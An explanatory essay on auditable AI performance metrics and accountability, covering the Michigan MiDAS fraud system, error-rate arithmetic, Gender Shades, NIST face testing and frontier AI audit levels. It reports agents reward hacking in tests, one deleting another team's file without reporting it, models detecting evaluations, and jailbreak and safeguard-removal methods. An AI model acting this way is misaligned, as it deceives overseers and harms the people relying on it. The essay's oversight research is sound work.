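# Auditable Performance Metrics for AI: Transparency, Accountability and Human Oversight

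## What performance records and audits are, and how they hold someone to account

Auditable performance metrics are measurements of an AI system's behaviour in real use that someone other than its owner can check. An AI system in use makes mistakes that can be counted, such as a credit model turning down people who would have repaid or diagnostic software missing a tumour. A *performance metric* is a number calculated from such events by a stated rule, such as the share of decisions that were wrong. A *performance record* is a set of metrics collected over time in real use, along with the data and definitions behind them. Most of the data comes from *logs*, which are automatic, time-stamped records of what a system did. An *audit* is a structured check of a system or organisation against a stated standard, ending in a reported conclusion.

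Interest in such records comes from the fact that companies and public agencies now leave decisions about jobs, benefits and medical care partly to software whose workings outsiders cannot see. In the foreword to *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the US Government Accountability Office's framework for people who manage and audit AI, three of the agency's officials ask how anyone can know that an AI system is doing its job without independent means of checking. The people who have to answer are those at the *provider*, the organisation that develops or supplies the system, and at the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

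People disagree about how much a performance record can help to extract that answer. Some expect publication to achieve much of this, because customers, journalists and regulators react to bad numbers. Others think outsiders learn little until auditors get inside the company. More sceptical people fear that audits based on metrics mostly give systems respectability they do not deserve. The disagreement is hard to follow without a clear definition of accountability.

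### Actor, forum, consequence

Accountability had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions", wrote Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 paper about the European Union. He proposed a narrow definition that writers on AI have since adopted. One party, the actor, is accountable to another, the forum, if the actor must account for what it did and give its reasons, the forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may suffer consequences as a result. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist.

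Some scholars would count a relationship as accountability once the actor reports, justifies and debates, even if no sanction is possible. Bovens disagrees, arguing that the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from merely providing information. But Bovens prefers the broader word "consequences", since an ombudsman with no power to fine anyone can still win redress, and bad publicity can end a career. The forum need not impose the consequence itself. Many audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but cannot enforce them, and leave it to parliament to press the minister. Similarly, an academic who audits a hiring tool can expose problems but cannot enforce changes, and may have no equivalent of parliament to press for them.

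Transparency is not enough for accountability under this definition. Bovens treats open information as a prerequisite, because a forum needs something to examine, but disclosing information does not in itself mean that any particular forum scrutinizes it. A company can post its error rates on a web page that nobody is responsible for reading, and owe no reply to anyone who does read it. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue*, call transparency the foundation of accountability. This is compatible with Bovens's point, because they also want responsible parties identified and some form of redress.

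The actor must also be a person or an organisation, because software cannot feel obliged to answer and nobody can usefully fine it. Xia and colleagues list "the computer as scapegoat" among the standing barriers to accountability. They also list what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. AI makes this problem worse, since one firm may train a model, another build it into a product and a third use the product on the public.

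### From log to consequence

A performance record holds an actor to account through a sequence of steps: a log, a metric computed from the log, a record that someone publishes or inspects, an audit against a standard, a judgement, and a consequence. An episode in Michigan included all of these steps, though not in this order.

During the recession that began in 2007, Michigan's auditor general found that the state's unemployment agency may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024). The agency, short of money, hired private vendors to build MiDAS, an automated system to detect fraud. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). People paid penalties and lost wages and tax refunds before the state admitted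 error, the public radio station WKAR (2017) reported. When agency staff re-examined 22,427 of the flagged cases, they found no fraud in 20,965 (93%) of them, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017), a construction unions' site.

Claimants sued in 2015, before anyone published that figure. The state's attorney general announced a settlement of their class action in 2022, which State of Michigan (2022) describes as compensation for people "falsely accused by their government". Bridge Michigan reported that the final order divided $20 million among more than 3,000 people after nearly nine years of litigation. Both the metric and a court with power over the agency helped hold the agency to account.

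The sequence stops if any link is missing. Staff could reopen the Michigan cases only because records of them survived. Results can't be rechecked without logs, yet *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that AI developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, though the EU's AI Act makes logging a legal duty for high-risk systems. Even when logs exist, they may contain personal data that a firm cannot legally share without consent. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, includes this among the many obstacles it gathered from three workshops and 87 papers.

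Without a metric, each side can pick the log entries that support its case. GAO therefore wants metrics to be "precise, consistent, and reproducible", so that a second person with the same logs arrives at the same number. *Measure*, NIST's playbook for managing AI risk, also advises organisations to record the metrics they considered but did not use, which makes it harder to swap in a more flattering number later.

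If nobody outside an organisation sees its performance record, only the organisation that a high error rate would embarrass knows what the rate is. To prevent this, the organisation can publish the record or let a body with the right to ask questions inspect it confidentially. Either way, readers need a standard, because they cannot judge a figure such as "5% of decisions wrong" until someone has stated what is tolerable. NIST tells organisations to define acceptable limits for a system's performance and to plan what they will do when the system goes outside them.

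AI auditing most often lacks the last two links. A participant in the NIST workshops complained that it was unclear what the plan is once monitoring finds an anomaly. Birhane, Steed and Ojewale (2024), in *AI auditing*, looked at audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, academics and consultancies, and found that only some led to the accountability outcomes the auditors wanted. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies Bovens's definition to AI as a chain of steps and writes that "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Kun adds a final step, updating the system, reasoning that punishment is only a means of protecting the next person. Michigan made such a change in August 2015, when the agency began requiring trained staff to review every potential fraud case (State of Michigan, 2017).

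### Who audits, and when

An organisation's own staff conduct *internal audits*. They can read the source code and training data, and fix a fault before release. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders tend not to believe internal audits, partly because the results are seldom shared outside the organisation. Audit firms, researchers, civil society groups and others with no stake in the system conduct *external audits*. *Regulator-run audits* are also external, but the auditor has legal powers and can check whether a system complies with the law.

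The most independent auditors, whom the public has most reason to trust, often have the least access to the system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes what each kind of auditor can typically see. Internal teams can see the whole system. Hired third parties get a partial view under controlled conditions, and regulators get the same or more. Outside researchers and ordinary users usually have only *black-box access*, which means they can send inputs and see outputs.

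Government audits can also be divided between internal and outside auditors. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on US agencies, proposes audit units within each agency but argues that these are not enough, since they may share the blind spots of the teams they review. It would add the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the agencies' inspectors general as outside auditors, with a central office focusing on the most important systems.

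*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) judges AI audits against aerospace certification, which requires an independent external auditor, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence from the level at which the fault would occur. A fault of the whole aircraft, for example, calls for a test of the whole aircraft. The paper reviews 58 documents on AI audits that look beyond the model to the system around it. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", 46.6% involved the system's own developers, and about two-thirds divided the work among several roles without making clear who was accountable for the result. Some audits also gathered evidence at the wrong level. One claimed to audit systems for classifying melanoma but measured only the model's scores. The equivalent mistake for a fraud detector would be to test the model on old claims and ignore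 what happens after the letters go out.

Tests before release take place under controlled conditions, on data somebody chose. They catch many faults before people are harmed, but Rao and colleagues give several reasons why they cannot establish how a system will behave after release. The same input can produce different outputs on different days. Users do things that testers did not imagine. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently elsewhere.

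Monitoring a system in use finds problems that tests miss. Regulators call this *post-market monitoring* when it is a provider's continuing duty. One such problem is drift, which GAO divides into data drift, a change in the inputs compared with the training data, and model drift, a change in the relation between inputs and predictions. A participant in GAO's expert forum gave the example of a system trained on 2019 traffic, which might have been little use in 2020, when the pandemic emptied the roads. How often a system needs checking depends on its task. A phishing detector needs more frequent checks than an image recogniser because phishers change their methods to avoid detection, while pictures of an object change slowly.

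*Human oversight* means that people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. It covers two different jobs. One is reviewing single decisions. GAO borrows a Singaporean scheme in which a person may be in the loop (the AI recommends and the person decides), on the loop (the person supervises and can take over) or out of the loop. How reliably such people catch errors is a separate empirical question. The other job is reviewing the system as a whole. This falls to an institution, which asks how often reviewers overrule the system, whether errors are rising and whether the system should run at all. A claims officer who spots a false accusation helps one claimant, but someone needs a performance record to compare hundreds of such corrections and tell that the tool is broken.

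### Reading the numbers

Suppose an agency runs 10,000 benefit claims, 200 of them fraudulent, through a fraud-screening tool. The tool flags 500 claims, of which 120 are fraudulent. It therefore flags 380 legitimate claims, misses 80 fraudulent ones, and correctly leaves 9,420 unflagged.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Honest | 380 | 9,420 | 9,800 |
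| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all claims that the tool sorted correctly, which here is (120 + 9,420) / 10,000, or 95.4%. A tool that flagged nobody would score higher, at 98%, because it would be right about all 9,800 honest claims. When what a tool looks for is rare, its accuracy mostly reflects that rarity, so a vendor who advertises accuracy alone reveals very little about the tool.

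*Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, 120 / 500, or 24%. It matters to investigators, who will spend about three-quarters of their time on honest people, and to anyone who has just been accused. *Recall* is the share of actual fraud that the tool catches, 120 / 200, or 60%. The 80 frauds it misses are *false negatives*, which matter to whoever manages the budget. The *false positive rate* is the share of honest claims that the tool wrongly flags, 380 / 9,800, or 3.9%. It matters to honest people about to file a claim, whose chance of being falsely accused is roughly one in 26.

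The 3.9% false positive rate and the 24% precision describe the same 380 mistakes, and a press office can choose which figure to publish. Precision also depends on how common fraud is among the claims. If 2,000 of the 10,000 claims were fraudulent, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, the tool would flag 1,200 frauds and about 310 honest claims, and precision would rise to 79%. A tool tested on claims with an unusually high share of fraud will therefore be less precise in ordinary use.

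The Michigan figure was of the same kind. Michigan Public wrote that the system was wrong 93% of the time, but the review covered only flagged cases. It therefore measured precision, at about 7%, but not how much fraud MiDAS missed. The auditor general had earlier complained about missed overpayments and uncollected penalties, a recall failure, and the agency's remedy then failed on precision.

Disputes over fairness can also depend on the choice of metric. COMPAS is a tool that US courts have used to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that analyses of the same data can reach opposite conclusions when nobody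 has specified the criterion in advance.

### How much a sample can show

Agencies rarely know the truth about every claim. An auditor draws some decisions at random, examines them again and counts the errors. Say the auditor checks 200 decisions and finds 10 wrong. The estimated error rate is 5%, but another 200 would probably have given another number. The 95% *confidence interval*, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the sample, runs here from about 2.7% to 9%. (That is Wilson's method. The simpler textbook formula gives 2% to 8% and is less reliable when errors are few.)

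The width of the interval matters when there is a limit to enforce. This sample proves neither a breach of a standard that allows 4% errors nor compliance with one that allows 8%. Checking 800 decisions and finding 40 wrong would narrow the interval to between 3.7% and 6.7%, which is enough to show compliance with the 8% limit but not a breach of the 4% limit. Halving the width takes about four times as many checks.

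The error rate may be above zero even when an audit finds no errors. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct decisions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 200 checks without an error, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1.5%. To support a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000 decisions, a provider needs about 3,000 checks without an error, all on the same version of the system.

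Recall is even harder to check. An officer who reviews only flagged claims can estimate precision but will not see the 80 frauds among the 9,500 claims that the tool let pass. A random sample of 200 of those claims would contain one or two frauds on average, far too few to estimate recall reliably.

People who test AI models often skip this arithmetic. In February 2026, NIST's *New Report* introduced a statistical guide and warned that common ways of reporting results on benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions used to compare models, can fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. The guide distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in the set from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in their accuracy on the set without differing significantly on the wider population. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST's separate draft guidance on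 evaluation recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals or standard errors.

A confidence interval accounts only for the chance variation in random sampling. If Michigan's 22,427 re-examined cases had been a random sample, the 93% figure would have had a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point. In August 2017 the agency finished a wider review of more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%, and refunded $20.8 million, WKAR reported. The two reviews covered different sets of cases, so neither percentage can be calculated from the other. Anyone who wanted to apply the 93% to the remaining accusations would first have needed to know how the agency chose the 22,427 cases.

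## The case for publishing performance results

Supporters of publication think outsiders can do much to hold a company to account without inside access. A tester puts competing products through the same test, scores them by the same rule and publishes the results under the companies' names. Supporters need not believe that a good score proves a system safe. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, accepts that independent evaluations cannot give confident assurance of safety, but calls them "a critical part of incentivising best efforts at improving safety".

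### How publication is meant to work

Publishing performance results most obviously helps buyers. A police force shopping for face-recognition software cannot easily test every product, because good assessments are expensive. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University called cost a significant barrier at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). Every buyer can use the results of one public test, and a supplier that expects customers to check them has a reason to score well. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and public leaderboards, said at the same workshop that benchmarks can create an incentive to perform better in a particular way.

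Publication also helps the named companies fix their products, especially when the results are broken down by group. If a product misclassifies 35% of dark-skinned women and almost no light-skinned men, its engineers know where to start looking. They could learn little from an overall error rate of 12%. Public embarrassment also gives the company a reason to pay for the work.

When a tester publishes a result and releases the data or at least the method, researchers and journalists can rerun the test, catch mistakes in it and extend it to products the first tester left out. Legislators also learn what is achievable. A supplier may tell them that its error rate is the best the technology allows, and they have little basis for disputing this until a competitor's better figure is public. New York City has gone further by requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools.

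### Gender Shades

The founding example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a study of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Joy Buolamwini, then at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, examined commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. They reported that none of the companies documented how its product performed on the existing benchmarks for this task. The Face++ terms of use disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

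Public tests existed, but they covered darker-skinned people poorly. NIST evaluated gender classifiers in 2015 using country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one widely available set of test faces and 86.2% of another.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries where people's skin colour was towards one end of the range, light or dark, and where women held a high share of seats in parliament. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. The researchers grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They labelled each person male or female from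 names, titles and appearance, because the products offered only those two answers. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through all three products.

| Error rate, 2017 | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

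Microsoft could truthfully have advertised 93.7% accuracy on this set. The overall error rate is the average of the groups' error rates, weighted by group size: (0.213 × 20.8) + (0.250 × 6.0) + (0.233 × 1.7) + (0.303 × 0.0), or about 6.3%. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the people in the portraits but accounted for 4.4 of those 6.3 percentage points, or some 70% of Microsoft's mistakes.

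The sample was small, but the gap in error rates was too wide for chance to explain. The sample included about 270 darker-skinned women, which puts the 95% confidence interval for Microsoft's error rate in that group at roughly 16% to 26%. Microsoft's system made no errors on about 385 lighter-skinned men, so by the rule of three its true error rate for them was probably below 0.8%.

Photo quality might have explained the pattern, since the European parliaments tended to post sharper portraits than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the range of skin types was wide. The pattern held there too, and everyone Microsoft's system misclassified in the South African set was a darker-skinned woman.

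*Gender Shades* defines accountability as reporting performance for each subgroup and actively working to close the gaps. This definition is looser than Bovens's because it specifies no forum or consequence and depends on publicity to provide both.

### What happened after the audit

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested that assumption. In August 2018, they ran the same portraits through the three named companies' current products and through products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

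All three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months of it. Their error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.72 to 8.3 points overall. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, had error rates in 2018 similar to those of the named companies in 2017. Amazon's product misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.50%, with overall error rates of 8.66% and 6.60%.

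This is good evidence, but not proof, that naming companies changes what they do. The comparison has no 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos, which may also have improved over the year from a worse start. If so, some of the named companies' gains reflect progress across the industry. The companies also weren't assigned to the two groups at random. Buolamwini and Gebru had chosen Microsoft and IBM partly for their large investments and market share, and companies like that might have fixed the problem sooner even without being named.

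Accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had singled out, which seems to suggest that the audit caused the improvement. But this group also had the most room for improvement, since an error rate of 0.3% can't fall much further. The timing is harder to explain without the audit, because three competitors on two continents released new versions within months of its embarrassing results being published.

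The improvement may also not extend beyond the test photos. Buolamwini and Gebru had made their portraits available for download, so the companies could see them before the retest. A company might have tuned its product to official portraits of politicians without improving it for a darker-skinned woman photographed in bad light. Raji and Buolamwini could have ruled this out by retesting on new faces, but they used the same 1,270 people.

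Even with these doubts, the retest made it hard for a supplier to tell a legislator that a thirty-point gap was unavoidable, because three companies had greatly reduced the error in a short time.

### Face recognition in 2025 and 2026

*Gender Shades* measured how well systems guess someone's sex, which is a different task from recognising who they are. NIST measures recognition, and has run public tests of face technology since 1999. In December 2019 it published results by age, sex and race or country of birth for nearly 200 algorithms, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations*. Most of the algorithms performed differently for different groups. NIST said it meant the results to inform policymakers and help developers.

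Testing continues in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which covers verification. In verification, software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. *FRTE Demographics* treats the two kinds of error separately. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. It often results from poor photography, such as underexposure of dark skin or a camera set at the wrong height. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people. False positive rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, for instance because the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from some group.

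To compare algorithms fairly on false positives, NIST sets each one's threshold so that it wrongly matches 3 pairs in 100,000 overall. It then calculates the false positive rate for groups defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, pairing people only with others from their own group. Dividing the worst group's rate by the best group's gives a ratio, where 1 means parity. An algorithm that wrongly matched 1 pair in 100,000 in its best group and 50 in its worst would have a ratio of 50, but a buyer couldn't see that difference from the overall figure alone.

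These figures do not apply directly to police searches, in which software compares one face with a whole gallery. If each search simply made 12 million comparisons at that threshold, it would return about 360 wrong people. Real search systems need a much stricter threshold, and some work differently, so NIST tests them separately. The demographic table also dates from March 2025, so it cannot cover algorithms submitted since.

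Suppliers clearly think buyers care about the rankings. ROC (2025) advertised itself as the leading American-made system in NIST's results. In August 2026 the French company Idemia announced that it had come first in most of the search scenarios (SecurityWorldMarket, *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results*, 2026). It also claimed over 40% fewer errors in identifying visa applicants than its 2025 entry (ID Tech Wire, *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests*, 2026). These examples show companies returning to the same public test and competing on it, as supporters of publication predict, but they don't show that any customer changed supplier because of a ranking.

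### A public tracker for AI agents

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan extended the idea to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by themselves. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes safety test results for 78 model releases on 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats by finding a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the job properly.

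In one test, an agent told to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeated each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

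Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in between 8.0% and 19.5%. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 50.9% and 62.8% of runs respectively.

A difference of that size matters to anyone choosing a model to work unsupervised. Smaller differences are less reliable. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a buyer should not put much weight on its lead over the best Gemini 4 model. Repeating the same 25 scenarios more often would reduce this uncertainty only partly, because the models might behave differently in other scenarios.

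British tests show how much the cheating rate depends on the tasks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, AISI counted any shortcut that broke the rules or went outside the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported rates of 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 12.6% for its GPT-5.6-Sol and 14.1% for the older GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model. The differences among the three could easily be due to chance. Nobody can compare these rates with Gray Swan's scores to learn whether OpenAI's models have become more honest, because the models, the tasks and the definition of cheating all changed.

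Gray Swan's cheating score also does not measure how much damage the cheating does. A run in which an agent fools a scoring script counts the same as one in which it destroys a colleague's work. The score covers only one hazard, and the ranking can reverse on another. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The results also come from tests and contain nothing about what any customer's agents did at work, so they are not a performance record.

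Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. This guards against the weakness in the *Gender Shades* retest, but outsiders cannot inspect the questions to decide whether they agree with the company's definition of cheating. They must also take some of its independence on trust. Faisal reports that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but that it pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy.

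It is too early to know whether developers will respond. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies' safety practices and gives each company recommendations, shows how difficult it will be to tell. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller safety frameworks, but they did so as American and European legal deadlines approached. Publicity may have helped, or the companies may only have been preparing for the law.

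### Does anyone read the numbers?

Most people will never read a NIST report. The one on demographic effects is about 1,500 pages long, and the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* complains that some readers drew misleading conclusions from it. The association represents an industry that sells the technology, but such results are hard to interpret. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the National Academies workshop that decision makers usually have to choose quickly and cannot become experts in everything they consider. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research added that nobody can interpret a measurement without considering the assumptions behind it.

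The best reply is that publishing results can work even if only a few people understand them, provided those people can act on them or spread them. For Microsoft, IBM and Megvii to update their products, it was enough that people inside those companies understood the result and cared who else had seen it. The public did not have to understand false positive rates. Competitors also have good reason to study each other's scores, and a journalist can summarize the main finding in a sentence.

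Expert readers can also correct one another. The Security Industry Association argues from NIST's data that the most accurate algorithms show "undetectable" differences between groups. Anyone can use the same data to point out that a particular police force uses a less accurate algorithm. A legislator can also draw a conclusion the association may not have intended, that if the best products have no detectable gap, it is possible to comply with a law that requires a very small one.

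This reply works less well when the people harmed are not the customers. Unemployed people in Michigan could not take their claims to another agency with a more accurate fraud detector. A published error rate could have helped them only if a court, a newspaper or the legislature had used it.

Even expert readers may learn from a public test that a product fails without learning why. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected the training data, but the companies had not said what data they used. Other researchers outside the companies looked for the cause. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) tested how far various features of a face affected the classification. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021), reviewing this line of research, reports experiments in which skin type by itself had very little effect. If that is right, the software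 handled something else badly that was associated with darker skin, and the companies were much better placed to find out what it was because they had the training data.

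## The case for independent auditors with inside access

Buolamwini and Gebru could run their portraits through products on the open market. Outsiders can't do this with a powerful model that a company uses only internally, and testing a product doesn't show how well the company protects that model from theft. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information is not enough to determine whether such companies deserve trust. Many of the important details are confidential, sometimes for good reason, since a full account of a model's safeguards would help people break them. Even when details are made public, interpreting them often requires an expert.

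Advocates of independent AI audits model them on the financial audit, in which an accountant reads a company's private books and publishes an opinion that investors can use. They want the same for developers of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The auditor would check the company's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against outside standards. The board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report, while the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair.

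Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that test AI models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain business from the proposal. That is a reason to examine what inside access adds.

### What black-box access cannot reveal

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares black-box access with deeper kinds. *Grey-box access* adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model gives to possible next words. *White-box access* gives the auditor the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the intermediate values it computes, and lets the auditor train it further. *Outside-the-box access* covers training data, source code, documentation and the company's own test results.

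An auditor limited to querying a model can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If a model fails dangerously on one ordinary prompt in ten million, an auditor who sends 100,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure, while users who together send a billion will see about 100. Choosing prompts that seem likely to cause failures improves the auditor's odds, but mostly for the kinds of failure the auditor has thought of.

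White-box access lets an auditor search for failures more effectively, by calculating which small changes to an input would push the model towards one. This finds inputs that people would be unlikely to try, such as apparent gibberish that gets a chatbot to answer requests it would normally refuse. Auditors without this access can search open models, whose weights anyone can download, and try the resulting attacks on closed ones. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this method. But when such an attack fails, the auditor learns little about whether a direct search of the closed model would have succeeded.

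Further training can reveal abilities that a model does not normally display. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid this safeguard. An auditor who can run the same kind of experiment can find out what someone could do with a stolen copy of the model.

Inside access may also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations in which the chatbot did not pander, while a white-box auditor can test whether the values computed inside the model differ between users who call themselves conservative and those who call themselves liberal. If nothing inside the model distinguishes the two groups, it has no basis for treating them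 differently. However, the auditor's tools may have missed the difference, and Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect.

Outside-the-box access, such as access to training data, is often more useful for finding the cause of a problem than access to the model itself. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the training data was the cause but could not inspect it. Researchers who inspected some widely used training sets found child sexual abuse material that earlier users had overlooked.

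*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries work on any kind of model and carry less risk of leaks than deeper access. The paper also argues that they show how the system would behave in practice, though this assumes that the model does not detect the test and change its behaviour, which some models have done. The two papers are compatible, since this one does not settle when auditors need more access. Queries were enough to measure how often gender classifiers erred on a set of portraits, but they are much weaker evidence about rare failures, the causes of errors, or what happens once someone removes the safeguards.

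Companies worry that deeper access will leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run their analyses on the company's own servers without copying the weights, or work on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear plants. They add that a company's employees may be a bigger risk than its auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them. Remote-access technology is less mature. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both the model and the auditor's tests, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials involved only small models not in commercial use.

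### Four levels of assurance

Readers cannot tell from the word "audited" whether the auditor spent three weeks sending prompts or three years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four *AI Assurance Levels* to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Access to the AI systems | Estimated cost |
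|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box, plus samples of training and testing logs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box, for all models | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including hardware and tamper-evident logs | Several million dollars a year |

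At level 1, the auditor examines one system, reads some internal documents and interviews a few key staff, but takes most of what the company says on trust. The auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests, and obvious gaps in the safeguards, but cannot tell whether staff follow the documented procedures or whether the company has another, undisclosed model. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues say the first audits at this level include METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk of its models sabotaging people's work.

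A level 2 auditor relies mainly on first-hand evidence. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests, confirms that the model under audit is the one customers use, reads records of past incidents and release decisions, and asks staff in several departments how they really make those decisions. Level 2 matters most for performance metrics, because it can expose a company that published only its flattering results. It can also catch sloppiness and policies that the company doesn't follow in practice. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

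Level 3 removes the need for most of that trust. Auditors may examine any system or decision, and they monitor the company continuously for years. They also track how it uses its computing power, since a large amount of unexplained use could mean a secret training run. They could expect to catch most concealment, but not a scheme that involved tampering with the monitoring equipment or several parties working together.

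At Level 4, auditors would treat the company as a capable opponent. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They should detect even small hidden training runs, though a completely new method of evasion might still work. Brundage and colleagues envision using this level to check, for example, that the United States and China were keeping an agreement on AI safety.

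They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon. Levels 3 and 4, they judge, are not yet feasible. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

The two levels they recommend now are therefore the two that cannot rule out a determined lie. These levels protect mainly against error and carelessness. That protection is worth having, but the public may expect more. Financial auditors have struggled for decades with the belief that a clean audit means there was no fraud.

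### Auditing the company as well as the model

An auditor who assesses a model correctly can still misjudge the company that made it, a mistake Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. The company may have a well-behaved public chatbot but also a riskier model that only its own researchers use. It may put strong safeguards on the chatbot but store the weights insecurely, so that a thief could run the model without those safeguards. Combining safe parts can also create new risks. A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation might still do harm as part of an agent that breaks a long job into steps that each look innocent.

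They therefore want auditors to examine all of a company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Knowing how the company makes decisions helps the auditor judge the other evidence. For example, a safety report deserves less weight if its writer was under pressure to approve a launch.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, similarly argue for auditing the process as well as the product. Someone can tamper with training data in ways that leave no visible trace in the finished model. They compare AI to medicines and nuclear power, where inspectors cannot establish safety from the end result alone.

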